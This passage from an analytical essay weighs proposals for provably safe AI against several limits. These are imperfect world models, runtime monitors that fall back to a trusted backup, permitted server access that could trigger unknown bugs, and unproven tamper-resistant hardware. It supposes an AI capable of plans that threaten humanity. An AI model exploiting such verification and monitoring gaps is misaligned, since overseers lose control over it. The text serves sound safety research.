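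They also argue that if an AI system can make complicated plans reliable enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect of every action the verifier allows. The attacker's knowledge might also be inside a neural network, in a form that no proof could use.

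Their last reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then test the assumptions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could correct their machine model after comparing it with real systems. But engineers design computers to behave predictably, and models of living cells or human behavior would probably have more errors that are harder to find.

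Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if the world stops matching the model. Linux's sched_ext protects against bad schedulers in a similar way. A monitor helps only if it can detect the problem in time to act.

Other software can cause the same difficulty as the physical world. A verifier can enforce a specification that restricts which servers a program may contact. But if the program may contact a database server, an ordinary sequence of requests could trigger an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the proof would also need an accurate model of the server.

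People who rely on a proof also have to know that it describes the system they are using. A kernel can check the exact bytes it is about to run, but a customer of an online service can't see which program the provider has loaded. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-resistant hardware that refuses to run programs without valid proofs. Customers would then have to trust the hardware's design and manufacture, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.
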